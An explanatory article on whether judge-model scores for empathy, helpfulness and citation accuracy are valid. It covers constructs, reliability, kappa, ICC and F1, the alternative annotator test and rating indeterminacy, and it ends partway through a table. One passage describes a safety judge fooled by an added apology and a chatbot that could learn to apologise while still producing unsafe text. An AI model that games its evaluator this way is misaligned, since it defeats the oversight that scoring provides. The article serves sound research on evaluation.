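# Scoring empathy, helpfulness and citation accuracy with judge models: how valid are the scores?

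## What a judge model's score is and what would make it valid

A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to rate, label or compare the output of another system. Developers use judge models for qualities that a program cannot check against an answer key, such as whether a reply to an unhappy person is kind, or whether a cited document supports the sentence that cites it. The judge usually returns a number. Deciding what that number means, and what evidence would justify relying on it, is a measurement problem of a kind social scientists studied long before language models existed.

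Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has lost her job, cannot sleep and feels useless. The chatbot replies: "I'm so sorry. Losing work you cared about hurts, and lying awake over it makes the days harder. Try getting up at the same time every morning. It halves the time people spend awake at night." The last sentence links to a hospital leaflet on sleep, which recommends a fixed waking time but gives no figure. A judge model reads the exchange and returns "empathy 4, helpfulness 5, citation accuracy 3".

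### How the number comes about

To get those scores, a developer wrote an instruction to rate the answer, added a rubric (the written criteria and the descriptions of the scale points) and pasted in the user's message and the reply. The model then generated text, a word or a fragment of a word at a time, and a short program extracted the digits. Unlike the marks on a thermometer, which are set by the freezing and boiling points of water, the 4 for empathy corresponds to a fixed amount of empathy only so far as the rubric describes a 4 and the model follows that description. The 3 for citation accuracy is even harder to interpret. It may mean that the leaflet supports half of the claim, but if the developer left the leaflet's text out of the prompt, the judge had little basis for the score beyond how plausible the claim sounded.

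The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, though other groups were trying the same thing at the time. Zheng and colleagues wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, where human votes were slow and expensive to collect. Their prompt for grading a single answer told the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. That one rating covered all six qualities, and they conceded that a fuller evaluation would separate them.

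They also converted GPT-4's grades of single answers into pairwise comparisons, which matched its direct comparisons 97% of the time on opening questions, excluding ties. They took this as a sign of "a relatively stable internal rubric". But the result shows stability only for one model under one prompt. They also expected absolute scores to fluctuate if the judge model changed, which would be unlikely if the scale had a meaning independent of the judge.

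### Construct, reliability and validity

Empathy is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that raters can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain the idea to computer scientists by comparing height with socioeconomic status. A ruler measures height fairly directly, but a researcher has to estimate socioeconomic status from some combination of indicators such as income, education and occupation. Whether a leaflet supports a sentence can be judged more directly than empathy can, although someone still has to decide how to treat half-supported sentences.

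Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a broad idea such as "empathy" must first be given an explicit definition, which is then turned into an instrument (here the rubric, the prompt and the judge model together) that produces a score. They complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad idea to the instrument without defining the idea. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared four published or newly written frameworks for rating empathy in text. One rates whether the reply showed an understanding of the person's feelings. Another also rates how much unsolicited advice the supporter gave, and counts such advice as a fault. The chatbot's tip to the sleepless user about waking times would lower its score under the second definition but not the first,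 so "empathy 4" alone doesn't show which definition the judge applied, if it applied either.

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct, for a given use. Jacobs and Wallach borrow a pair of short questions for them: "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" Their height example shows why an answer to one does not settle the other. Write the *n*th measurement of a person's height as

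ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ the error of that measurement. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements closes in on h. Heights on dating websites do not behave that way, because people overstate them, and men overstate them more than women. Add a constant overstatement b to the equation and the average closes in on h + b, however many measurements go into it. Asking a judge model to score the same reply fifty times likewise shrinks the scatter and leaves the bias where it was. A thermometer welded to a fixed reading, in the image that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, would be perfectly repeatable.

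*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of three AI agents planned a trip. Rodrigues had given the booking agent a wrong destination. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, compared each output with six facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them. When all the agents could read each other's output, the share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which Rodrigues interpreted as errors spreading through the team. But the judge also flagged an agent for correctly reporting a teammate's mistake when it wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

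Rodrigues then had three judge models from three vendors relabel 1,832 saved outputs, separating the wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to somebody else. With every mention counted, the new judges reproduced most of the rise (0.200). With only assertions counted, the difference was −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to 0.004). Rodrigues withdrew the claim that errors spread, which an earlier preprint had made from similar runs. No human has checked the new labels yet, the shared-output condition had only ten trials, and a few later runs found small increases, so the true effect may not be zero. The lesson about measurement is better supported than the estimate. Capable judges from different vendors all made the same mistake when asked the same badly chosen question, and more repetition would not have exposed it.

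A published reliability figure may not describe the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists, then computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, on the 180 answers with usable verdicts. The coefficient was 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 on verdicts known to contain no errors. When Zhu held the judge's error rate fixed in simulation and varied only how widely the answers differed in quality, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A team that reported 0.52 as its judge's reliability would mostly be reporting how widely its answers differed in quality.

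### Face, convergent and discriminant validity

Evidence for validity takes several forms, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it accumulates by degrees, with no threshold at which a score becomes valid. Face validity means that the scores look plausible. A judge has some face validity if it scores the earlier reply 4 and "get over it" 1. Scores that look implausible are probably useless, but a judge model can easily make its scores look plausible, because it can write a fluent explanation for nearly any number.

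Convergent validity means that the scores agree with another, already validated measure of the same construct. For judge models, that measure is nearly always a set of human ratings. Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of agreement by comparing GPT-4 with 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. On opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes and the humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and the result matters now mainly because it launched the practice. Agreement with human ratings supports a judge model's validity only to the extent that the ratings are themselves valid. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and counts arrests as crimes. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of other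 tools that count arrests as crimes, and the correlation would hide the flaw they share.

A score has discriminant validity if it doesn't track things it isn't meant to measure. Some American health programmes chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, assuming that cost reflects need. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, because Black patients had cost the system less than white patients with comparable needs. The score reflected access to care as well as illness. An empathy score would fail in the same way if it rose with the length of a reply or with an opening "I'm so sorry", or if a good overall impression raised both the empathy and helpfulness scores (the halo effect).

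Jacobs and Wallach list further kinds of validity, which concern whether an instrument covers the whole construct, whether its scores predict related outcomes or agree with what people already know about the construct, and how acting on the scores affects people.

### Four uses of a score

The evidence a developer needs also depends on what the score is for. People use judge scores to rank systems, assess single answers, track quality over time and reward a model in training.

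To rank systems, a judge only has to put their average scores in the right order. Marking every system half a point too low doesn't change the ranking, but errors that differ between systems can distort it. In Rodrigues's teams, for example, sharing outputs made agents quote each other more, and the quotations drew the flags. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for closely matched chat models to nearly 100% for models of very different quality, so a ranking is most reliable when the systems are far apart and it is least needed.

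When a score is used to judge a single answer, errors no longer average out. Zhu's judge wrongly credited answers with 10.4% of the checklist points they lacked, and wrongly denied them 0.1% of the points they contained, so a pass mark would let through too many answers and hardly ever reject a good one. A team can find this imbalance by measuring error rates in each direction against trusted labels, but an overall correlation can hide it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used a judge to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a moderate overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, yet its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Much of the overall correlation reflected differences between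 prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

To track quality over months, the judge must stay the same or somebody must measure how it has changed. Both are hard because vendors retire models, and a model's name is sometimes an alias that does not identify the exact version, as Rodrigues found when trying to record which models the agents had run on. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the judge as a variable. Its main panel has four sizes of one model family, Qwen3, and four releases of another, MiniMax-M2, so that the effect of size can be measured separately from the effect of a new release.

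Scores used for training need the strongest evidence of validity, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which adding an apology to an unsafe text could lead a safety judge to label it harmless. A chatbot trained against such a judge could learn to apologise and still produce unsafe text. Adding a second judge as a check may give less protection than it seems to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three LLM judges with classifier-like models that return only probabilities over the permitted answers. On criteria with ordered scales, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

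### The case against judge models and the case for them

The apology example is part of a wider argument by Chehbouni and colleagues that researchers adopted judge models before properly testing their validity. Researchers assumed that the models can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale well and cost little. Reliability has been studied at length, they write, but the evidence on validity consists largely of face validity and a shaky sort of convergent validity. On face validity, the studies they reviewed asked whether judges' explanations are coherent, or whether writing them brings scores closer to human ones, but not whether the explanations reflect how the model arrived at its score.

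On the second point, the human ratings are themselves in doubt. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how researchers have used SummEval, a popular set of human-rated news summaries. The original raters saw five summaries at once and scored their fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition they had been given. Later researchers asked judge models to score summaries one at a time, on scales from 1 to 3 in one paper and up to 100 in another, and one team gave no definition of fluency. Researchers who correlate those scores with the original ratings are therefore comparing answers to different questions.

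The practical case for judge models is that they can score thousands of replies, and Chehbouni and colleagues accept that they generally cost less than human raters. They add that using judge models could spare people from reading traumatic material. The human raters that judge models replace are also not usually experts. Kumar and colleagues had three experts, a pool of crowdworkers and several judge models rate 200 supportive conversations. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the median expert rating was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Pairs of experts reached 0.58 with each other, but this does not quite show that Gemini matches an expert, because the median of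 three experts is a steadier target than any one of them.

For empathy in text, Kumar and colleagues partly answer the objection, because they checked whether experts agreed with each other before holding the judge to the experts' standard. Their evidence does not by itself carry over to another rubric, a newer judge or a different purpose. Wallach and colleagues recommend examining validity again in each new context, and holding it to a higher standard where the stakes are high. A developer who wants to know whether this year's chatbot is kinder than last year's could reasonably start from evidence like Kumar and colleagues'. If the score will decide whether a reply reaches someone in distress, the developer also needs to know how often the judge passes a reply that a trained reader would have stopped.

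## Choosing the human standard and measuring agreement with it

A developer who checks a judge model against a trained reader has chosen whose opinion to use as the standard. The developer could instead have asked a crowdworker to rate the reply to the sleepless user, or asked the user herself, and the three might reasonably disagree. A counsellor could mark down the tip about waking times as unsolicited advice, even if the user found it the only useful line.

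### Whose judgement counts

When a score is meant to measure an answer's effect on the person who received it, that person's rating has the strongest claim to be the human standard. Kumar and colleagues describe empathic communication as an attempt to make someone feel understood. Yet in Perceived Empathy, one of the frameworks they tested, outsiders rate how far they think a reply would make the other person feel understood. They are predicting something the recipient could report directly. But each recipient usually rates a conversation only once, so a researcher can't tell whether a low rating reflects a poor reply or the recipient's bad day. Recipients also aren't necessarily qualified to check an answer's citations.

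Experts are suitable raters for constructs that a profession has defined. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which proposes a way to test judge models, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend experts wherever possible and highly trained crowdworkers at the very least. Longer instructions are a poor substitute for training, because crowdworkers on small paid tasks tend not to read them, according to research that Kumar and colleagues cite. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a team that can afford only one expert treat that expert's ratings as the standard and test whether the judge matches them better than non-experts do.

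Lay raters make sense when the question is how ordinary users see an answer, but the choice of users matters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with the raters of DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people of known age, education, gender and race. Four models passed a test of whether they could stand in for one of the raters. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed against the Latinx raters.

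### How many raters, and how well they agree

One rating per item is seldom enough. If two raters' scores correlate at ρ₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

*PainterBench* (2026) applies the Spearman-Brown formula to human ratings of how creative a drawing is. A single rating had a reliability of 0.39. Averaging eight ratings per drawing raised the reliability to 8 × 0.39 / (1 + 7 × 0.39) = 0.84, and five ratings would have been enough for 0.75.

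The formula works only if raters' errors are independent, but someone who is harsh on one item tends to be harsh on the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for such habits when estimating how many raters per item a reliable statistical test needs. The best number rose from 40 to 100 on the DICES dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Few teams will pay for that many raters, but a team with three can still measure how much they disagree, and should do so before looking at the judge's scores.

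A judge that matches the raters' majority on 65% of replies is doing well if a typical rater matches the majority of the others 67% of the time, but poorly if that figure is 95%. Human agreement varies widely between tasks. In the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used, it ranged from 0.01, for preferences between synthetic voices, to 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even among Kumar and colleagues' experts, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, depending on the question. Low agreement can mean that the question is vague, that the raters are unsuited to it, or that people simply differ, and a developer can't tell which from the number alone. Agreement figures should also be reported with their sample size. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed human evaluations of long texts and recorded whether each paper reported agreement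 and how many samples the figure came from.

### Agreement on a small table

Imagine that a human rater and a judge model both score 100 replies for empathy on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Human: 2 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Human: 3 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which the two scores match, here 20 + 24 + 20 out of 100, or 64%. It is easy to understand, but it makes a judge look better than it is when one category dominates. For example, the experts who rated the SummEval news summaries for consistency with the source article gave the top mark of 5 in 89% of cases. A judge that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would agree with them 89% of the time.

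*Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own mix of scores:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the table, pₑ is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.45. The judge achieves 45% of the possible improvement over chance. The judge that always answers 5 gets a kappa of zero.

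Plain kappa treats a 1 scored as a 3 no worse than a 1 scored as a 2. *Quadratically weighted kappa* multiplies each disagreement by the square of its distance:

κw = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of items that the human scored i and the judge scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The table has 32 one-point disagreements, each with a weight of 1, and 4 two-point disagreements, each with a weight of 4. Their weighted total is 32 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 48. Chance would produce 48 one-point and 18 two-point disagreements, for a weighted total of 48 × 1 + 18 × 4 = 120. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 48/120 = 0.60.

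Suppose the same two raters had agreed on 18, 28 and 18 replies across the three scores, with 24 one-point and 12 two-point disagreements, and had used each score as often as before. Percentage agreement would still be 64% and kappa still 0.45, but weighted kappa would drop to 0.40. Weighted kappa is more informative on an ordered scale, though squaring the distance is a convention, and nothing about empathy makes a two-point error exactly four times as bad as a one-point error. The verbal labels for kappa are also conventions, such as the traditional description of 0.60 as "substantial" agreement. Kumar and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, and they compared the judge's kappa on each question with the experts' kappa on that question.

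*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of raters, including raters who each saw only some of the items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the set. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, alpha for the table is 0.60, the same as weighted kappa.

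### A lenient judge with a perfect correlation

Suppose humans score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The judge's scores rise linearly with the human scores, so r is 1.00, even though none of the scores match. Subtracting the averages x̄ and ȳ removes the judge's leniency from the calculation.

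The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), in its absolute-agreement form, keeps the leniency in. For a single rater, the formula is

ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

with n items and k raters. I, R and E are mean squares from an analysis of variance: I measures how far the items' average scores differ, R how far the raters' averages differ, and E what remains. In the example I is 3.33, R is 2 and E is 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.77. The other statistics vary widely on the same eight scores.

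| Statistic | Value for the lenient judge |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.71 |
| Single-rater ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.77 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

All six are correct, so a team that only wants to rank the replies can rely on this judge. But if the team releases every reply scoring 3 or more, it will release one that the human raters would have stopped, and the Pearson correlation does not show this. For this reason, Li, Zhao and colleagues preferred the ICC when they compared six judge models with twelve graduate students in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

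A bare "ICC" is ambiguous, because a second version describes the average of all k raters. For these four replies, that version is 0.87 (the Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other). The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If the humans had scored the four replies 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the judge had again added a point to each, the single-rater ICC would be 0.40 for the same leniency. Mixing easy and hard tasks can therefore hide disagreement. Li and colleagues found that their panel of judge models was highly reliable when they pooled 150 items from six benchmarks, but that the models agreed much less on the two benchmarks of open-ended quality.

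### Why F1 misleads on ordered scales

Many papers report F1 instead, a score meant for yes/no labels:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) are the items that both the human and the judge label "yes", false positives (FP) are those that only the judge labels "yes", and false negatives (FN) are those that only the human labels "yes". To apply F1 to a three-point empathy scale, someone has to decide which scores count as "yes". If only a 3 counts, the judge in the table has 20 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and F1 is 0.67. If a 2 also counts, F1 is 0.86, even though the judge's scores are the same.

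Class balance matters just as much. If the cut-off stays between 1 and 2 but F1 measures how well the judge finds the unempathic replies, the score is again 0.67. The judge makes the same 20 mistakes as before, but there are fewer unempathic replies, so each mistake affects the score more. The judge that always answers 5 on SummEval would score 0.94 at detecting consistent summaries.

Averaging F1 over the categories avoids choosing one as the "yes", but the result then depends on the number of categories. Merging scores 2 and 3 in the table raises it from 0.64 to 0.76. The average also barely reflects how serious the errors are. In the variant with twelve two-point errors instead of four, it falls only from 0.64 to 0.63, while weighted kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.40. There is also no accepted pass mark. Calderon and colleagues ask, "Is an F1 score of 0.6 sufficient?", and answering that requires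 knowing how well a human would have done.

### Single items and whole systems

A judge can be unreliable on single replies and still rank chatbots well. *Item-level agreement* compares human and judge scores reply by reply, while *system-level agreement* compares each system's average human score with its average judge score. Suppose the judge's errors on single replies have a standard deviation of one point, and two chatbots' true average scores differ by 0.3 points. On any one pair of replies, the judge's error is usually larger than that difference. With 400 replies per chatbot, the standard error of each mean is 1/√400 = 0.05 points and that of the difference is about 0.07, so the judge will almost certainly rank the better chatbot first.

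This works only for errors that cancel out, which a bias in favour of one chatbot does not. A system-level correlation is also unreliable when there are few systems, since five chatbots give only five data points.

Human rankings need a lot of data too. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), listeners compared synthetic voices in Indian languages. The ranking reached a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full results after about 100 listeners when there were seven systems, and about 200 when there were five. Beyond a certain point, adding sentences made the scores less uncertain but had little effect on the ranking. The study concerns speech and human listeners, so its numbers don't transfer to judge models. But if a team checks a judge against a ranking from a dozen human raters, a different dozen might produce a different ranking.

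### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding whether a team may replace its human raters with a judge model, a question that none of these statistics settles. The procedure requires at least three humans who have rated the same 50 to 100 items, and it tests whether the judge represents the group as well as one of its members does.

Suppose experts A, B and C score a reply 4, 4 and 2, and the judge scores it 3. With A left out, the remaining scores are 4 and 2. The judge is one point from each, while A matches one and misses the other by two points. Calderon and colleagues measure closeness on numerical scales by root mean squared error, and for unordered labels by the share of the remaining humans who chose the same label. The error here is 1.00 for the judge and 1.41 for A, so the judge wins. It also wins against B, who gave the same score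 as A, and against C, who is two points from both of the others. The judge therefore wins all three comparisons with a score that no expert gave. The method favours a judge that stays near the middle, and Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under this measure always gives the humans' average.

The analyst repeats the comparison for every item. Suppose that over 100 replies the judge comes closer than A 25 times, A comes closer 30 times, and they tie 45 times. A tie counts in favour of both, so the judge is at least as good as A on 70% of replies and A is at least as good as the judge on 75%. On a strict reading A is slightly better. But the judge is much cheaper, so Calderon and colleagues subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the human's figure. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's 70%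 is significantly above 75% − ε:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the human's average lead over the judge (here 0.05), s is the standard deviation of that lead across items, and n is the number of items. With the allowance for experts, p is about 0.02 and the judge beats A, before a correction for testing several humans at once. With the allowance for crowdworkers, p is about 0.25 and it does not. The *winning rate* is the share of humans whom the judge beats in this sense. At 0.5 or above, the judge passes.

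Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models passed in 25 of 56 attempts.

| Task (dataset) | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews (CEBaB-S) | Crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants (CEBaB-A) | Crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
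| Framing of climate articles (Framing) | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Relation between associated words (WAX) | Crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts (10k Prompts) | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth (LGBTeen) | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images (Lesion) | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes (KiloGram) | Crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0 of 6 |
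| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0 of 6 |

Adding four worked examples to the prompt enabled two models to pass on SummEval, so MT-Bench was the only dataset that no model passed. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of comparisons, slightly more often than two experts matched each other (66%), but it did not beat any of the experts in the test. Each expert had rated only about 80 comparisons, and a fail means that the data did not establish a pass, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts.

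A pass needs equally careful interpretation. On the consistency ratings in SummEval, where 89% of the human scores were 5, the only model to pass was Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly 5s. Its correlation with the human ratings across all four qualities in the dataset was 0.12. Calderon and colleagues consider their method's ability to detect this similarity a strength, and they offer a reweighted version for lopsided data. The reweighted version is surely the better choice for a developer who wants to find the few inconsistent summaries.

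The cost allowance, ε, is the weakest part of the procedure. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all of them failed when it was below 0.05. The verdict therefore depends on a number that the team picks. The suggested values are highest when the humans are experts, which is sensible if the aim is to save money but harder to defend if the team hired experts because mistakes are dangerous.

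The test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which rules out most crowdsourced data. In November 2026 Omar and colleagues, including all three creators of the original test, published a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and computes Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default the judge passes if disagreement (1 − α) rises by no more than a tenth. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay reliably above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested small open models and newer judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one kind of prompt, but no model passed on persuasiveness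 or hate speech. Better models have made it easier to justify replacing human raters, but the replacement still has to be justified separately for each task.

### When more than one rating is defensible

The statistics so far treat each human rating as that person's whole opinion. But suppose a user complains that she can't sleep, without asking for advice, and the reply says "Try getting up at the same time every morning." A careful rater asked whether this is unsolicited advice might find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, and pick one because the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise within a single rater.

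Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose raters are asked whether a reply gives unsolicited advice, and 35% answer yes and 65% answer no. Each rater may see only one acceptable answer, in which case 35% consider yes defensible. Or 20% may accept only yes, 50% only no, and 30% both, with this last group splitting evenly when forced to choose. In that case, 50% consider yes defensible. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, but a developer who wants to catch every reply that at least half of readers could call unsolicited advice would want to flag this one only in the second case.

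This can lead a team to select the wrong judge. If the human and the judge would both accept either answer, but the human picks no and the judge picks yes, the data show a disagreement that doesn't exist. The judge that agrees best with forced choices may just be the one that chooses between acceptable answers the way the humans do. Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks and found that the judge selected by forced-choice agreement could perform up to 31% worse than the one selected by their own method, which lets raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In a toxicity example from an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, the best judge ranked second to last under forced choice.

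The 31% figure is a worst case and rests partly on simulation. In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues had real forced choices from humans but no record of which other answers those people would have accepted. They therefore simulated the proportion of raters who would have accepted a second answer, varying it over the range they had measured in the judge models. When that proportion was low, a good forced-choice measure did nearly as well as theirs. The logical argument that forced choices lose information does not depend on the simulation.

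The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Alternatively, a team can let raters mark every acceptable answer, then compare the share of humans who accept each answer with the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it. A team that already has forced-choice data can get most of the benefit by collecting both forced-choice and mark-all ratings for about 100 items. Where only forced choices exist, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the full distribution of human answers with the judge's, instead of reducing the human answers to a majority vote.

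### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A judge can agree with humans more than humans agree with each other, although people often assume it can't. Two human ratings both contain error, whereas a perfect judge's rating contains none. If raters' errors are independent and two raters correlate at ρ₁, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at √ρ₁. For the drawings rated for creativity, that means 0.62 between the perfect judge and one rater, compared with 0.39 between two raters. Against the average of eight raters, the perfect judge would reach about 0.92, so the highest correlation a judge can reach rises as more people rate each item. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with Zheng and colleagues' raters slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other.

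Omar and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. In 49 of the 71 passes under their standard prompt, replacing a human rating with the judge's raised the panel's agreement. They suggest that in such cases the judge is a better choice than another human from the same pool. They could check this against the truth for one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which contains small photographs with known contents. Human raters label these correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

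Empathy has no such answer key. A judge that raises agreement among empathy raters has predicted their shared opinion better than one of them could, but it may have done so by sharing their mistakes or following the majority. In simulations with a large and a small group of raters who held different views, models that followed the large group usually passed Omar and colleagues' test, and models that followed the small one rarely did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, because even random answers can pass when human agreement is very low. Showing that a judge is better than its human raters requires evidence from outside the panel. For a citation, somebody can check the source, while for empathy the nearest equivalent is to ask the person who received the reply.

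## Choosing the question, the scale and the number of points

Developers have five common forms of question to choose from, and each throws away something different.

| Form | Example | Suits | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check | "Does the leaflet recommend a fixed waking time?" | Things that are either present or absent | Degree, and how close the call was |
| Short labelled scale | Four described levels of understanding | Qualities whose levels somebody can describe | Differences within a level |
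| Long numeric scale | "Rate the empathy from 0 to 100" | Sorting many replies | A shared meaning for each number |
| Pairwise choice | "Which reply is kinder?" | Choosing between two versions | How good either reply is, and how far apart they are |
| Pairwise choice with ties | The same, with "equally kind" as an option | Pairs that are often close | Slight preferences |

Yes/no checks work well for the chatbot's claim about sleep. One check would confirm that the leaflet recommends a fixed waking time, and a second would show that it doesn't contain the figure, which "citation accuracy 3" did not reveal. But a judge that is barely inclined towards yes and one that is almost certain return the same answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the verdict as a one-bit version of the probability behind it:

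P(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no))

Here q(yes) and q(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the words that count as each answer. A developer can rank a thousand replies by P(yes), whereas yes-or-no verdicts would only split them into two large groups.

Pairwise choice has the opposite weakness. It can detect a small difference between two replies, but "A wins" looks the same whether both are excellent or both are cruel. Comparing every pair also takes many more judgments as the number of replies grows. Ten replies need ten ratings but 45 comparisons.

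### Rewriting a vague item

"How empathic is this reply, from 1 to 5?" leaves the rater to define empathy, to guess what a 3 looks like, and to decide whether advice counts. A better item covers one part of the construct and describes every point:

*How well does the reply respond to the feelings in the person's message? Ignore any advice.*

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the feelings or dismisses them ("Get over it"). |
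| 1 | It offers only sympathy that would fit any bad news ("I'm so sorry"). |
| 2 | It responds to at least one feeling and connects it to the person's situation. |
| 3 | It does this for every feeling that the person expressed. |

The chatbot's reply to the sleepless user responds to her lost job and her bad nights but not to her feeling useless, so it gets a 2. A rater with the vague item could easily have given it a 5. Someone may reasonably object that a reply which answers one feeling well is better than one which merely mentions three, but that disagreement is now about a written sentence that the developer can change. Advice can have its own item, though whether to put both items in one prompt is a separate problem.

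A sensible scale has no more points than the developer can describe. If nobody can write down what separates a 6 from a 7, the choice between them depends on the judge model's own tendencies.

### What the rubric and the reference answer contribute

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed the scoring guidance in stages. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded the same answers to twelve Taiwanese exam questions under three conditions.

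| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Single-judge ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer (where one existed), criteria and scale levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
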